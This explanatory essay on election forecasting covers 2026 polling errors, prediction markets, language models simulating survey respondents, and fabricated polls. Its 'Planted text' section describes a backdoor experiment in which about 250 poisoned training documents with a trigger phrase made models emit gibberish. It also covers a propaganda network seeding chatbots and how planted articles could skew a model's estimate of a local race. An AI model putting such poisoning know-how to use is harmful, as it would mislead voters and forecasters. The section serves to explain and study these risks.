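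Morris attributed most of the 2026 miss to wrong guesses about who would vote, and his own data support this. His poll weighted all adults to match the 2024 result, which Trump won. But respondents who said they would definitely vote in 2026 had favoured Kamala Harris over Trump by 5.2 points in 2024, and The Voter Poll, a large survey of actual 2026 voters, found a similar margin of about 5. The definite voters in Morris's poll favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the actual margin of 14. The models that relied most on whether people had voted in the past seem to have done worst.

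The Trump voters in the poll also seem representative. Among those who would definitely vote, 9% planned to vote Democratic, compared with 7% in The Voter Poll. This somewhat eases Matthew Tyler's concern that Republicans who answer polls may be unusually willing to switch. But The Voter Poll is also a survey, so both would miss people who avoid all surveys.

Kellner, a former president of YouGov, instead attributes about half of the miss to young voters. Democrats won those under 30 by 41 points, and the swing was larger than in any other age group, but he thinks the main polls missed this. The two explanations overlap, because young people vote irregularly and a model based on past turnout would leave many of them out. Weighting by past votes that respondents misremembered, which Nuttycombe and Foley had warned about before the election, could account for another 1 or 2 points.

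Some polls were much better than others. Stevenson compared the final polls of five firms in six close Senate races.

| Pollster | Races polled | Average error on the lead | Error in Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*/Siena | 6 | 2.10 | 5.0 |
| AtlasIntel | 6 | 2.42 | 6.2 |
| YouGov | 5 | 3.98 | 8.1 |
| InsiderAdvantage | 4 | 4.88 | no poll |
| Emerson | 4 | 7.15 | not given |

The ranking is rough because the firms polled different races and InsiderAdvantage's Kansas poll was three weeks old by election day. The 0.3-point gap between the first two firms is too small to rank one above the other. AtlasIntel overstated the Democrat in Alaska, Kansas and Ohio, so even in 2026 a firm's method could offset the general lean.

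Every firm with a published figure missed badly in Texas, where the Democrat James Talarico won by 12.1 points. The top three firms in the table questioned 5,034 likely voters there, and their average, weighted by sample size, put him ahead by 5.4 points. A random sample that large would have a margin of error of about 2.8 points on the lead, but the average was off by 6.7 points. Adding more polls of the same kind would not have helped, according to Meng's formula.

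Stevenson (2026), in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, found that the RealClearPolitics averages had the Republican ahead in two other races that Democrats won, for governor of Texas and for the Senate in South Carolina.

A shared polling error matters most when many races are close. Democrats went into the election with 47 senators and leads in seven Republican-held seats. According to Morris, quoted in Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026), they would win 54 seats if the polls missed as they had in the previous two midterms, and 50 if they missed as in recent presidential years. Fifty would have left them one short of a majority, because the Republican vice-president breaks ties. The polls missed in the opposite direction from those presidential years, and Democrats won 56. A difference of a few points in the shared error could decide whether they won a comfortable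 majority or none, so FiftyPlusOne's 79% was in effect a judgment about that error.

### Prediction markets as rivals

Traders on prediction markets offer a competing forecast. They can use the same polls and models, plus information that models leave out, such as a candidate's illness or reports of early voting. They lose money if they are wrong, which gives them a reason to be careful.

Market prices predicted the 2024 presidential race better than the models did. Just before the election, Polymarket's price for Trump was around 60 cents and the main models gave him about a 50% chance, so the market's Brier score was about 0.16 and the models' was 0.25. But this is a single event, and a forecaster who always favoured Trump would have done better than either.

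In *Prediction Markets? The Accuracy and Efficiency of $2.4 Billion in the 2024 Presidential Election* (2025), Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang examined more than 2,500 political markets from the last weeks of the 2024 campaign. Prices pointed to the right outcome in 93% of markets on PredictIt, a small exchange that limited how much each person could bet, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. The exchanges offered different contracts, some much harder to predict than others, so the percentages are not a fair ranking. The price differences between exchanges for the same contract, which persisted even near election day, are more telling than these percentages. If prices had reflected all the available information, traders would have bought on the cheaper exchange and sold on the more expensive one until the gap closed.

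In 2026 the final prices on Polymarket and Kalshi ranked behind the top two models and ahead of the rest for both chambers. A *New York Times* analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that markets did no better than forecasts for most of the campaign but pulled ahead as election day approached and the polls and forecasts went out of date. FiftyPlusOne's own account of the analysis, *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (Morris, 2026), says that FiftyPlusOne had the best record over the whole campaign but acknowledges that markets were better on individual races in the final days.

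From late May to the election, Kalshi's price for a Democratic Senate averaged 51 cents and FiftyPlusOne's probability averaged 57%. Somebody who trusted the model and bought at 51 cents would have nearly doubled their money, but on a single bet that had a 43% chance of losing, according to the model.

Such bets are a fairer test when there are many of them. The economist Rajiv Sethi, who also replied to Gelman's post, pointed to a study that gives a model's forecasts to an imaginary trader with a fixed budget. The trader buys and sells as the forecast and the market price diverge, and the profit or loss measures the model's accuracy. The study tested forecasts by *The Economist* and FiveThirtyEight for the swing states in 2020 and for congressional races in 2020 and 2022. Sethi suspects that an imaginary trader who relied on coin tosses would lose a lot of money, which would settle one part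 of the dispute with Grimmer and colleagues much sooner than 148 years. But the test measures skill only relative to the market, and a model could profit merely because the real traders were bad at their job.

Williams (2026), in *Prediction markets vs. polls*, reported for Fox that markets had picked the winners of several key 2026 races better than late polls. This comparison favours the markets, because polls are not forecasts. The political scientists Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien have long argued that a poll lead has to be discounted to predict the result, since early leads tend to shrink. They found that forecasts based on polls adjusted this way beat market prices, and that prices added nothing to what the polls already showed. Markets did, however, do surprisingly well before scientific polling existed.

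If traders mostly follow the polls, market prices that agree with the polls are only weak evidence that the polls are right. In September 2026, Yglesias used market prices to check whether the polls were oversampling Democrats (*Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?*, 2026). The prices suggested that the polls were about right, but he doubted that they added much to what the polls already showed. The polls and the markets both turned out to have underestimated the Democrats.

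Prediction markets also had conspicuous failures in 2026. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026), pointed to surprises in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin. A list of surprises cannot show that prices are badly calibrated, because candidates priced at 20 cents should win one time in five. Testing that requires collecting all the contracts priced near 20 cents, including those nobody wrote about, and counting how many paid out.

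## 2023 to 2026: asking language models how people will vote

Only one or two people in a hundred answer a typical poll, so some researchers and companies have tried using language models in place of human respondents. A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next, and they have it answer as a particular voter might. Researchers call these invented voters synthetic respondents, and a collection of them a "silicon sample". The researchers and companies disclose that the voters are invented, unlike people who run bots that pose as humans in real surveys.

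### How to make a synthetic poll

Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, used the method to reconstruct the 2021 Czech parliamentary election, starting with 3,880 people from a representative survey. Forecasters more often draw voter types from a census-like list, in the same proportions as poststratification.

For each person, the team turned ten facts into a short first-person description in Czech. One described a 43-year-old man with a full-time job in a village in the Beroun district, who was rather uninterested in politics. It ended with "In the 2021 parliamentary elections, I voted for:". The model had to give the probability that he had voted and, if he had, the probability that he chose each party. The team sent each description separately so that one answer could not influence the next.

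The last step is to multiply each voter's chance of voting by their chance of choosing a party, then add up the results to get that party's total. The table shows this calculation for three invented Americans.

| Voter | Chance of voting | Chance of choosing the Democrat | Democratic votes | Republican votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired nurse | 90% | 40% | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Student | 40% | 70% | 0.28 | 0.12 |
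| Mechanic | 70% | 35% | 0.245 | 0.455 |
| **Total** | | | **0.885** | **1.115** |

The Democrat gets 0.885 of 2 votes, or 44%. If the researcher ignored turnout and gave each voter's whole vote to the candidate they were more likely to choose, the Democrat would get one vote in three, or 33%. The same model answers can therefore produce quite different polls.

Language models can also get turnout badly wrong. GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest of the four OpenAI models that Neruda and colleagues tested, gave 61% of respondents no chance of having voted, so turnout in its simulated election could not exceed 39%. Actual turnout was about 65%.

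### GPT-3 and ChatGPT as voters

The political scientist Lisa Argyle and her colleagues introduced the term "silicon sampling" in 2023. They used thousands of responses to the 2012, 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. They described each respondent to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and had it complete a sentence saying whom that person voted for. Its answers matched the person's real vote about 90% of the time.

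That is less impressive than it sounds, because the descriptions included each person's party and ideology. Most Americans who identify with a party vote for it, so simply assuming that everybody did could have come close to 90%. However, GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so its success with 2020 voters cannot have come from text about the result.

*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, published by Bisbee and his colleagues in 2024, is the best-known criticism. They had ChatGPT adopt the characteristics of people from the same survey and rate its feelings towards social and political groups. The average ratings were often close to the real ones, but the synthetic ratings varied far less. If half of a real sample rates a party at 10 out of 100 and the other half rates it at 90, a synthetic sample in which everybody answers 50 has the same average but doesn't show that people are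 divided over the party.

Bisbee and his colleagues also checked the links between people's characteristics and their opinions in the model's answers, such as how much older people's views differ from younger people's. Nearly half of these links differed significantly from those in the human data, and about a third of those that differed pointed the opposite way. The same prompt gave different results when the team reran it over three months.

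Newer models seem to have fixed the last problem without fixing the others. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a German study that ran the same survey on meat substitutes in three weekly waves, with human samples and 21 synthetic ones from ChatGPT, Gemini and Qwen. The synthetic samples had come to match each other well, but not the human answers. Their consistency makes them look more trustworthy than they are, because getting the same answer from a repeated synthetic poll shows only that the model is consistent.

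The results still depend on arbitrary choices in the prompt. Listing the same facts about each person in a different order can change the headline figure by 10 points or more.

### Memory or prediction?

Most tests of synthetic polls have a more basic flaw. A model's training text includes news reports, encyclopedia articles and poll results, so if the test election took place before training ended, the model may have stored the result. A model that simulates Wisconsin voters in the 2024 presidential election has almost certainly been trained on articles saying that Trump narrowly won the state, and on many more about which groups moved towards him. According to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, a good score in such a test "cannot separate modelling skill from memory".

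This is worse than the overfitting described in the earlier sections, because a researcher who fits an equation to past elections at least knows which results went into it. Nobody outside the company that trained a language model can say exactly which results it was trained on, and telling the model to ignore them doesn't guarantee that it will.

The Czech reconstruction has this problem, because the training data of all four models ran to October 2023 or June 2024, at least two years after the vote. The low average error that Neruda and colleagues report is therefore weak evidence that the method could have forecast the result. They describe their contribution as methodological, not predictive. They also sensibly tested the models on two questions with no personal details, one to be answered as an unspecified Czech resident and one asking directly for the election result. If a model does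 as well on these as it does with 3,880 detailed descriptions, the descriptions have not improved its accuracy.

Verasight, an American firm that sells surveys of real people, found a pattern that fits the memory explanation. In its *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, copies of commercial firms' methods came within 1.8 points on the generic ballot, a question that pollsters ask constantly and whose answers news sites report. On newer questions the same methods missed by as much as 12.8 points. An earlier test by Morris and Leff, in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, found typical errors of about 4 points on familiar political questions and about 10 points within subgroups, whose answers the press reports much less often.

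As with any election model, the solution is to publish the forecast before anybody votes, so that the training text can't contain the result. The text may still contain earlier polls of the same race, but every forecaster can use those.

### Two forecasts made before November 2026

Verasight ran such a test on 14 competitive races for the US Senate. The firm started from a list of 21 million kinds of voter, adjusted to match the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures for how many people identify with each party. It drew 1,000 personas for each state and used GPT-6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, to estimate how each would vote. It finalized the forecasts five weeks before the election, then compared them with the polling averages from the same day.

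| | Synthetic voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical miss on the lead (RMSE) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean | 5.7 points too Republican | 3.8 points too Republican |
| Winners named | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The squared RMSE equals the squared average lean plus the squared scatter around it. For the synthetic voters, 8.3² is about 5.7² + 6.0², and for the polls, 6.4² is about 3.8² + 5.2². The synthetic voters had both a larger lean and more scatter, and about two-thirds of the difference in squared error came from the lean.

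The list of voters may have caused some of that lean. Like the human polls weighted to the 2024 result, it contained too many Trump voters for the 2026 electorate. The errors were largest among young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. A model has the least information about how these voters will choose, because their last vote or their party is not a reliable guide.

The test was good, but by Grimmer and colleagues' formula, 14 races in one election provide only about as much information as two independent races if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Nine correct winners against ten is therefore not a meaningful difference. Verasight also has a commercial interest in the result. Morris of FiftyPlusOne co-wrote the study with two others, though he has no obvious reason to prefer polls to a cheaper substitute that worked.

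The second forecast erred in the opposite direction. *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026), written for the *PS* special issue on the midterms, used more elaborate personas to forecast the national House vote. Each had a biography and memories of important events, and some also received news. Before giving a vote, the model worked through the steps that psychologists think people follow when they answer a survey question. The team combined one week's answers into national and district estimates, using the same kind of regression and poststratification as the Xbox survey.

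The personas put the Democrats ahead by 18.7 points, while the polling average put them ahead by 8.7. Jonaitis and colleagues took the 10-point gap as a sign of the leftward bias that other researchers have found in language models. The Democrats won by about 14 points, so the personas' margin was 4.7 points too high and the polling average was 5.3 points too low.

On that one number, the synthetic poll was slightly better than the average of the real ones, probably by luck. The team says the uncertainty was large and the comparison does not establish how accurate the method is. If the same method had put the Democrats 10 points above the polls in 2024, when the polls already understated Trump by about 3 points, it would have missed by about 13 points.

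In the two tests, competent teams used language models to simulate the same electorate in the same autumn. One team's simulated electorate was nearly 6 points too Republican, and the other's was nearly 5 points too Democratic. The teams simulated different races, but public opinion was the same, so much of the error seems likely to have come from how each team built its personas. Neither team could have known before the vote which way its error would go.

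### Errors within groups

A model's estimate of the national vote can be about right while its estimates for groups of voters are badly wrong. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small open model, Llama 3.1, to simulate the votes of almost 11,000 real survey respondents from the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. The models predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly, but they misstated some groups' vote shares by 10 points or more.

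Both can be true. Suppose 70 of 100 voters voted Democratic and a model gets 15 of the 100 wrong. If it mistakes 8 Democrats for Republicans and 7 Republicans for Democrats, it estimates the Democratic share at 69%, almost exactly right. If all 15 are Republicans whom it labeled Democrats because most of the group votes that way, it estimates the share at 85%. Its accuracy for individuals is 85% in both cases.

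Asking the model the same question several times and taking the majority answer doesn't help, because the majority answer repeats any mistake the model makes consistently. Qi and colleagues also told the models to be fair, which in one case doubled a group's error. Removing information about the voter worked better, though not always. Without gender, the largest error for a gender group fell by 22% to 42%, and without education, Claude's largest error for an education group fell by 64%. But without race, the average group error rose by more than 40%. The models seem to have relied too much on gender and education, but to have needed race to make accurate predictions.

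Pew Research Center tested "digital twins", which *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) defines as models given detailed information about one real person so that they imitate that person rather than a general type. Smith (2026) reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults. Smith (2026) adds in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that the twins exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look almost universal.

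Verasight found the reverse. Compared with CNN's survey of 2026 voters, its synthetic respondents got the direction of most group differences right, with a correlation of 0.79, but made the differences too small. Both findings could be correct, because the way researchers get answers from a model affects the size of the gap. If 60% of one group and 40% of another support the Democrat, the gap is 20 points. A model that always gives the most likely answer for each group will report 100% and 0%, while one that gives cautious probabilities might report 55% and 45%. Verasight used probabilities, which would fit its result. A forecaster could easily correct a gap that is consistently too large or too small, but would have to know which it is.

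Personas also contain less information than they seem to. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a telephone survey of 1,206 people conducted after Taiwan's 2024 elections. Models received each person's demographic details and answers to 28 questions, then predicted that person's answers to 14 others.

| Method | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Always guess the commonest answer | 46.6% |
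| Statistical model, demographic details only | 47.0% |
| Best language model, details and 28 answers | 52.1% |
| Statistical model trained on the same survey, details and 28 answers | 58.3% |

The second row matters most to forecasters. Demographic details improved on a blind guess by less than half a point, and almost all the useful information was in the answers. A good persona therefore depends on a recent survey of humans, and any errors in who responded to that survey carry over to a synthetic poll built from such personas.

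The language models did worst on Taiwan's most sensitive question, whether the island should be independent or unify with China. They were right 23% of the time, compared with 56% for the statistical model. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the models hedge on such questions. Elections often depend on sensitive issues, so such hedging would matter in other countries too. According to Qi and colleagues, a study of the 2024 European Parliament elections found that the accuracy of simulated voters varied substantially between countries and languages.

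### The case for synthetic polls

The main argument for synthetic polls is their low cost. One provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, according to AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, simulated 60,360 respondents to a Singaporean survey with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for an estimated $604. Asking all the questions at once instead of one at a time cut this to $302, with no loss of accuracy. These estimates work out to $5 to $10 per 1,000 simulated respondents.

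But Meng's analysis warns against this sort of saving. A random sample of 60,360 people would have a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. The synthetic sample has no such margin, because all 60,360 answers come from the same model and share its mistakes. Lam and colleagues found that the synthetic averages were moderately close to the human ones, but the opinions varied too little and the correlations between them bore little resemblance to the real ones. They recommend using the method only with great caution.

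Supporters can point to better results outside elections. Ku and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 simulated 70 social science experiments, and the effects it predicted had a correlation of 0.91 with the real ones. Another team interviewed people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a model, which then predicted their answers to a standard survey 85% as accurately as the people repeated their own answers when asked again. Both studies are impressive, but neither helps much in forecasting an election, because a pollster who can interview a voter for two hours can also ask whom the voter supports.

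Ku and colleagues also defend language models against Bisbee's criticism that their answers vary too little. Answers from the two best language models had about 85% of the real spread, compared with 72% for the ordinary statistical model. Any method that predicts a person's most likely answer will tend to give too few unusual ones, so this fault is not unique to language models.

Companies that sell simulated surveys publish their own accuracy figures. StatSocial's *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* reports that its digital twins had an average error of 3.3 points, about the same as a good poll, on its core surveys of topics such as shopping, sport and health. Across all of the more than 40 surveys that the company checked, only 48% had an average error below 5 points. The company compared its results with figures published by Pew, Gallup and others, which may be in the underlying language model's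 training text. The number of people who watch sport is also easier to predict than an election result, because it hardly changes from year to year.

Companies with the opposite commercial interest have reached the opposite conclusion. Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, surveyed 996 Americans and tried to reproduce their answers with personas given anything from no information to full interview transcripts. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that Prolific's researchers found simulation suitable for exploring ideas but not for measuring opinion. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports another study in which digital twins did not reproduce the views of the people they copied.

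More information and better models do not reliably solve the problem. Verasight added, in turn, voter-file data, people's attitudes on related subjects, step-by-step reasoning and a more advanced model. Some estimates improved, but in the same version those of Trump's approval rating got worse, and those on immigration stayed badly wrong throughout. Verasight's explanation is that an ordinary regression learns from data how much each fact about a person should count, while a language model given only a prompt has to guess. If so, the obvious remedy is to train the model on real survey answers, which would require the pollster to pay for human interviews again.

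### Models that read polls and news

A forecaster can also skip the personas and have a model estimate who will win from the available evidence, as a human analyst would. Models are better at this than at simulating voters.

The earliest attempts used models to improve the old social media forecasts. Gujral, Awaldhi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Help Predict Elections?*, collected 403,917 tweets about the 2022 state elections in Punjab and Uttar Pradesh, India. After removing duplicates, they had two open models, Llama 2 and Zephyr, identify the party in each of the remaining 241,301 tweets and score the sentiment towards it. This method improves on the word lists of the early Twitter studies because the prompt for Zephyr allowed for tweets that praise one party while attacking another.

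The team then turned the scores into vote shares with five formulas and averaged the results. For most parties, the averages were closer to the official result than the opinion polls and exit polls were. But the individual formulas gave inconsistent answers, and the team compared them after the result was known, as the German and Argentine researchers had done. The team collected tweets until March 8, 2022, a day after voting ended, so this was not a forecast. The models also came out in 2023, and their training data could have included the result.

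The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, avoids this problem with ForecastBench, a running test that asks only questions whose answers nobody knows yet. The questions cover economic figures, conflicts, share prices and events that people bet on, and a small part of them concern elections. In October 2025 the institute reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people chosen for their excellent forecasting records. The best language model at the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, better than the general public. From the trend, the institute projected that the models would catch up with the superforecasters around November 2026. The models available now are much more capable than GPT-4.5, so the gap has probably narrowed or closed.

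This doesn't show that models can forecast elections better than the methods described earlier. In the first round of ForecastBench, in 2024, the best entries were models whose prompts included the current market price for the event. A model that has the price can score well by repeating it. Likewise, a model that searches the web before an election will find the polling averages, the published forecasts and the prices on Polymarket. If it gives Democrats a 95% chance of winning the House, it may only be repeating Silver Bulletin's forecast.

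A forecaster can test for copying by running the model twice, once with polls and forecasts in its sources and once without them. If published forecasts give a candidate an 80% chance, and the model gives 80% with those sources but 55% without them, nearly all of its lean toward the candidate came from the sources. A forecaster can also average the model's forecasts with the published ones over many races and check whether the average is more accurate than the published forecasts alone. If it is not, the model has added nothing, just as Erikson and Wlezien found that market prices added nothing to polls.

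A model that copies the polls also copies their errors. In 2026 the polls understated the Democrats by about 5 points nationally, and a model that relied on them would have done the same, however well it reasoned. People could then have mistaken its agreement with the polls for independent confirmation, as they did when they used market prices to check the polls.

When researchers test a model with web search on a past election, limiting the search to pages dated before the vote isn't enough to hide the result, because publishers update old pages. An article from October may now link to the result or have a headline that an editor rewrote in November.

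### Planted text

A model that learns from the web can also learn from text that somebody put there to mislead it, either during training or later, when it searches for current information.

In an October 2025 experiment, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute added documents containing a secret trigger phrase to the training text of language models of different sizes. About 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in a prompt. The number was roughly the same for the smallest and largest models, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text.

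However, making a model react to a phrase that appears nowhere else is much easier than changing its estimate of a well-known candidate, because thousands of genuine articles about a presidential race contradict a false one.

The evidence on live searches is mixed. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, studied a Moscow-based network called Pravda, which published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently aimed more at search engines and AI systems than at human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Later that year, researchers who tested four chatbots for the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* put the figure at about 5%. The chatbots mostly cited the network on obscure subjects that reliable sources had hardly covered, and the researchers thought this lack of coverage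 explained the problem better than deliberate manipulation did.

If they are right, national forecasts are fairly safe and local ones are not. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model estimates a race by averaging the leads reported in the articles it finds, and somebody plants 50 articles that put the Republican 10 points ahead. In a Senate race with 200 genuine articles that have the Democrat 4 points ahead, the average falls to a Democratic lead of 1.2 points. In a state legislative race with only five such articles, it becomes a Republican lead of 8.7 points. Real models do not average this way and may ignore sites that look unreliable, but there is still little other information for them to use in the second race.

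False official results can also mislead a model, even if nobody planted them for that purpose. The official figures for Russia's 2021 Duma election appear in many news reports and reference works, while estimates of the result without ballot stuffing appear in far fewer. A simulated Russian electorate could match the official result well because the model had learned the falsified figures.

In the experiment by Jonaitis and colleagues, personas that received news gave the Democrats a larger lead than those that did not, although the uncertainty was large. Distorting a survey of humans requires faking many interviews, but all 14,000 of Verasight's personas got their answers from one model. Anybody who changed how that model answered questions about a candidate would have changed the whole poll.

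## 2010 to 2026: invented polls and machine-written survey answers

Making up a poll, or having a program answer a real one many times, is a simpler way to corrupt a forecast than planting articles that might mislead a language model. In the 1930s and 1940s, interviewers invented answers. Since 2010, polling firms have also been suspected of doing so.

### Research 2000

Daily Kos, a left-leaning American political blog, paid the firm Research 2000 for election polls and for a regular survey of how people felt about Barack Obama and other politicians. In June 2010 three analysts, Mark Grebner, Michael Weissman and Jonathan Weissman, found patterns in the firm's published figures that real interviews almost never produce.

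Research 2000's survey gave separate percentages for men and women. Whether a percentage rounds to an odd or even number is a matter of chance, so the two figures should both be odd or both be even about half the time. They matched in 776 of 778 pairs, which has a probability of about 1 in 10²²⁸.

A forger could easily create this pattern by accident. Someone who decides that 51% of adults like a politician, with men 8 points lower and women 8 points higher, writes down 43% and 59%. Adding a whole number to 51 and subtracting the same number from 51 always gives two odd numbers or two even ones, and the same is true for any other whole-number starting point.

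The analysts also found that results for separate groups rose and fell together far too closely, and that figures far too rarely stayed the same from one week to the next. In a genuine weekly poll of 2,400 people whose opinions are not changing, the rounded figure should repeat in about a quarter of weeks. Someone making up numbers may feel that a new poll should show some change.

Poynter's *Daily Kos accuses Research 2000 of fabricating or manipulating poll data* quotes the blog's founder, Markos Moulitsas, who could not tell whether some or all of the data were false. The firm's president insisted it had conducted every poll properly. Daily Kos sued and the two sides settled, so no court decided the question. Morris (2026) states without qualification that the firm faked its Obama tracker for over a year. The odd-and-even pattern is very hard to explain innocently. It proves that somebody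 altered or invented the figures for men and women, but it doesn't prove that the firm interviewed nobody.

Most suspect polls leave less evidence of whether they were invented. Gelman (2017) recalls a 2008 poll from the consulting firm Prince & Associates that *The Wall Street Journal* reported. The poll may have been real, but the firm never showed that its sample represented any wider population.

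### Median Strategies

In August 2026 an unknown organisation called Median Strategies appeared online, promising trustworthy polls without party funding. It published three polls, all invented, on the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin and the races for governor of Nevada and mayor of Los Angeles.

The Los Angeles poll put Mayor Karen Bass about 12 points ahead of Nithya Raman, a city council member. Bass's campaign shared it as evidence of momentum, the *California Post* covered it, and social media accounts that collect polls passed on Median's figures. *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) explains why the main poll databases did not include them. Median had not said who ran the firm, and Mary Radcliffe, head of research at FiftyPlusOne, noticed that the Wisconsin release did not name the source of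 the voter list or the company that supplied part of the sample. FiftyPlusOne and *The New York Times* asked for the missing information, got no reply and left the polls out. RealClearPolitics did not list them either.

A *Los Angeles Times* reporter then asked to speak to Median's pollster, and on August 17 the firm admitted the fraud. It called the polls a "short-term social experiment" on how unverified polling spreads. Rahil Prakash, the 21-year-old recent graduate behind the polls, told The Guardian that he wanted to see whether fake polls could get through easily (*Website behind widely shared fake election polls run by 21-year-old*, 2026). FiftyPlusOne wondered whether the experiment was just an excuse, since the firm confessed only after several organisations had asked questions it could not answer.

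Nobody could have identified the Wisconsin poll as a fake by its accuracy. It had Francesca Hong beating David Crowley by 23 points, and Crowley won by half a point, according to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America*. But genuine polls also had Hong ahead by double digits, according to *Why polling chaos could create big problems for American politics* (2026), a *New York Times* article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. A forger who knows the other polls can always invent one with a similar error.

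### Real interviews, altered answers

The Public Sentiment Institute, a Florida pollster, interviewed people before the state's Republican primary for governor but then changed some of their answers. Jay Collins, the lieutenant governor, was polling in the twenties. The firm found this implausible, so it picked out Collins supporters whose other characteristics resembled those of a rival's voters and moved them to the outsider James Fishback. In the primary, Collins finished in the mid-twenties, as the unaltered answers had indicated, and Fishback got 10%.

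Pollsters routinely weight their data, which changes how much each person counts but not what they answered. Changing the answers has a much larger effect. Suppose 125 of 500 voters choose Collins and 50 choose Fishback, so Collins leads by 15 points. If the pollster switches 50 people from Collins to Fishback, each switch changes the gap by two votes, and Fishback leads 100 to 75, or by 5 points.

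The firm itself disclosed this in a review of why its polls had failed, and called it the project's most consequential error. It also blamed an overestimate of how many young people would vote, an ordinary mistake. But FiftyPlusOne had already found in public spending records that Fishback's campaign paid the firm $1,575 on June 9, the day before the firm released a poll of the race. The firm named no sponsor for that poll or the next, and stated that no campaign had paid for a third, in August. The payment does not prove that the firm moved the voters to please a client, but an analyst with no connection to Fishback would have had less reason to doubt the data in that direction.

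FiftyPlusOne permanently banned the firm and deleted its polls. It also suspended Patriot Polling, whose chief executive had received $1,500 from the same campaign in January. Twelve days after the payment, Patriot released a poll that it presented as its own idea. FiftyPlusOne kept Patriot's old polls and relabelled them as partisan, because it had evidence that Patriot had hidden a client but not that it had altered answers.

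### Wedgewood Polls

Radcliffe had said in August that Median might have got through if it had given plausible answers. Wedgewood Polls, which had appeared in June, was already giving them. When *The New York Times* and FiftyPlusOne asked who its pollsters were, how they drew their samples and who paid for the polls, it replied in detail. FiftyPlusOne confirmed that one of the two people the firm named had worked in polling before. *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* (Greene, 2026) reports that the *Times* listed about 15 Wedgewood polls between June and October. *The Polling Pretenders* (LoGiurato, 2026) reports that the firm's polls also entered averages that CBS News, NewsNation and *The Hill* used.

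*FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data* (Radcliffe, Morris and Burton, 2026) reports that FiftyPlusOne began investigating Wedgewood in October, after a tip that came with evidence. Wedgewood's latest poll at the time, of the US Senate race in Mississippi, had the Republican only 4 points ahead. The firm had released it hours after a well-known forecaster unexpectedly changed its rating of the race. FiftyPlusOne asked for the raw data, and Wedgewood sent a file.

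Wedgewood said that it had used Pollfish, a company that recruits people through apps and websites to answer surveys for small rewards. The file was too clean for a sample collected that way. Such samples are usually lopsided, but Wedgewood's was 67% white and 31% Black before weighting, fairly close to the state's real makeup, so it would have needed little weighting. Pollsters use the design effect to measure how much weighting reduces the useful size of a sample. Wedgewood's was 1.18, so 600 answers would have been worth about 508. In a large academic survey of 2024 voters it was 2.4, which would make 600 answers worth 250.

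FiftyPlusOne then paid Pollfish $900 to interview 600 people in Mississippi, to see what a real file looked like. This sample was 48% white and 48% Black. The best evidence was in two columns of code numbers that pollsters normally ignore. Roughly half of the respondents' ID numbers in the genuine file began with a hyphen, but none did in Wedgewood's. Pollfish also appears to number its interviews in the order people finish them, so the numbers should rise with completion time. In Wedgewood's file the two were unrelated.

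FiftyPlusOne presented its findings to Wedgewood on October 20. The firm replied in a public statement that it had fabricated nearly all its data, in what it too called an experiment. It claimed that its Nebraska poll was real. The donors who paid for that poll included the head of data science at a site that collects polls, according to Greenwood (2026) in *'It's Misinformation'*. It remains unclear who ran the firm. Cathell (2026), in *What we know about who's behind the fake polling operation Wedgewood Polls*, found differing accounts.

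Two days later the website of a related pollster, SoCal Strategies, went offline. The same source had told FiftyPlusOne that some of SoCal's polls were false too, and Radcliffe, Morris and Burton were still waiting for the firm's explanation (*More pollster funny business uncovered by FiftyPlusOne*, 2026).

Details that a forger had overlooked exposed both Research 2000 and Wedgewood. But those details, including the hyphens, are now public, so the next forger can copy them.

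### What a false poll does to an average

Suppose nine real polls of a race all show the Democrat ahead by 2 points, and somebody invents a tenth showing a lead of 12. The mean lead rises to 3 points, while the median, the middle value when the polls are in order, stays at 2. The table shows the effect of adding more invented polls and of having few real ones.

| Honest polls at +2 | Invented polls at +12 | Mean | Median |
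|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 3 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 9 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.3 | 2 |
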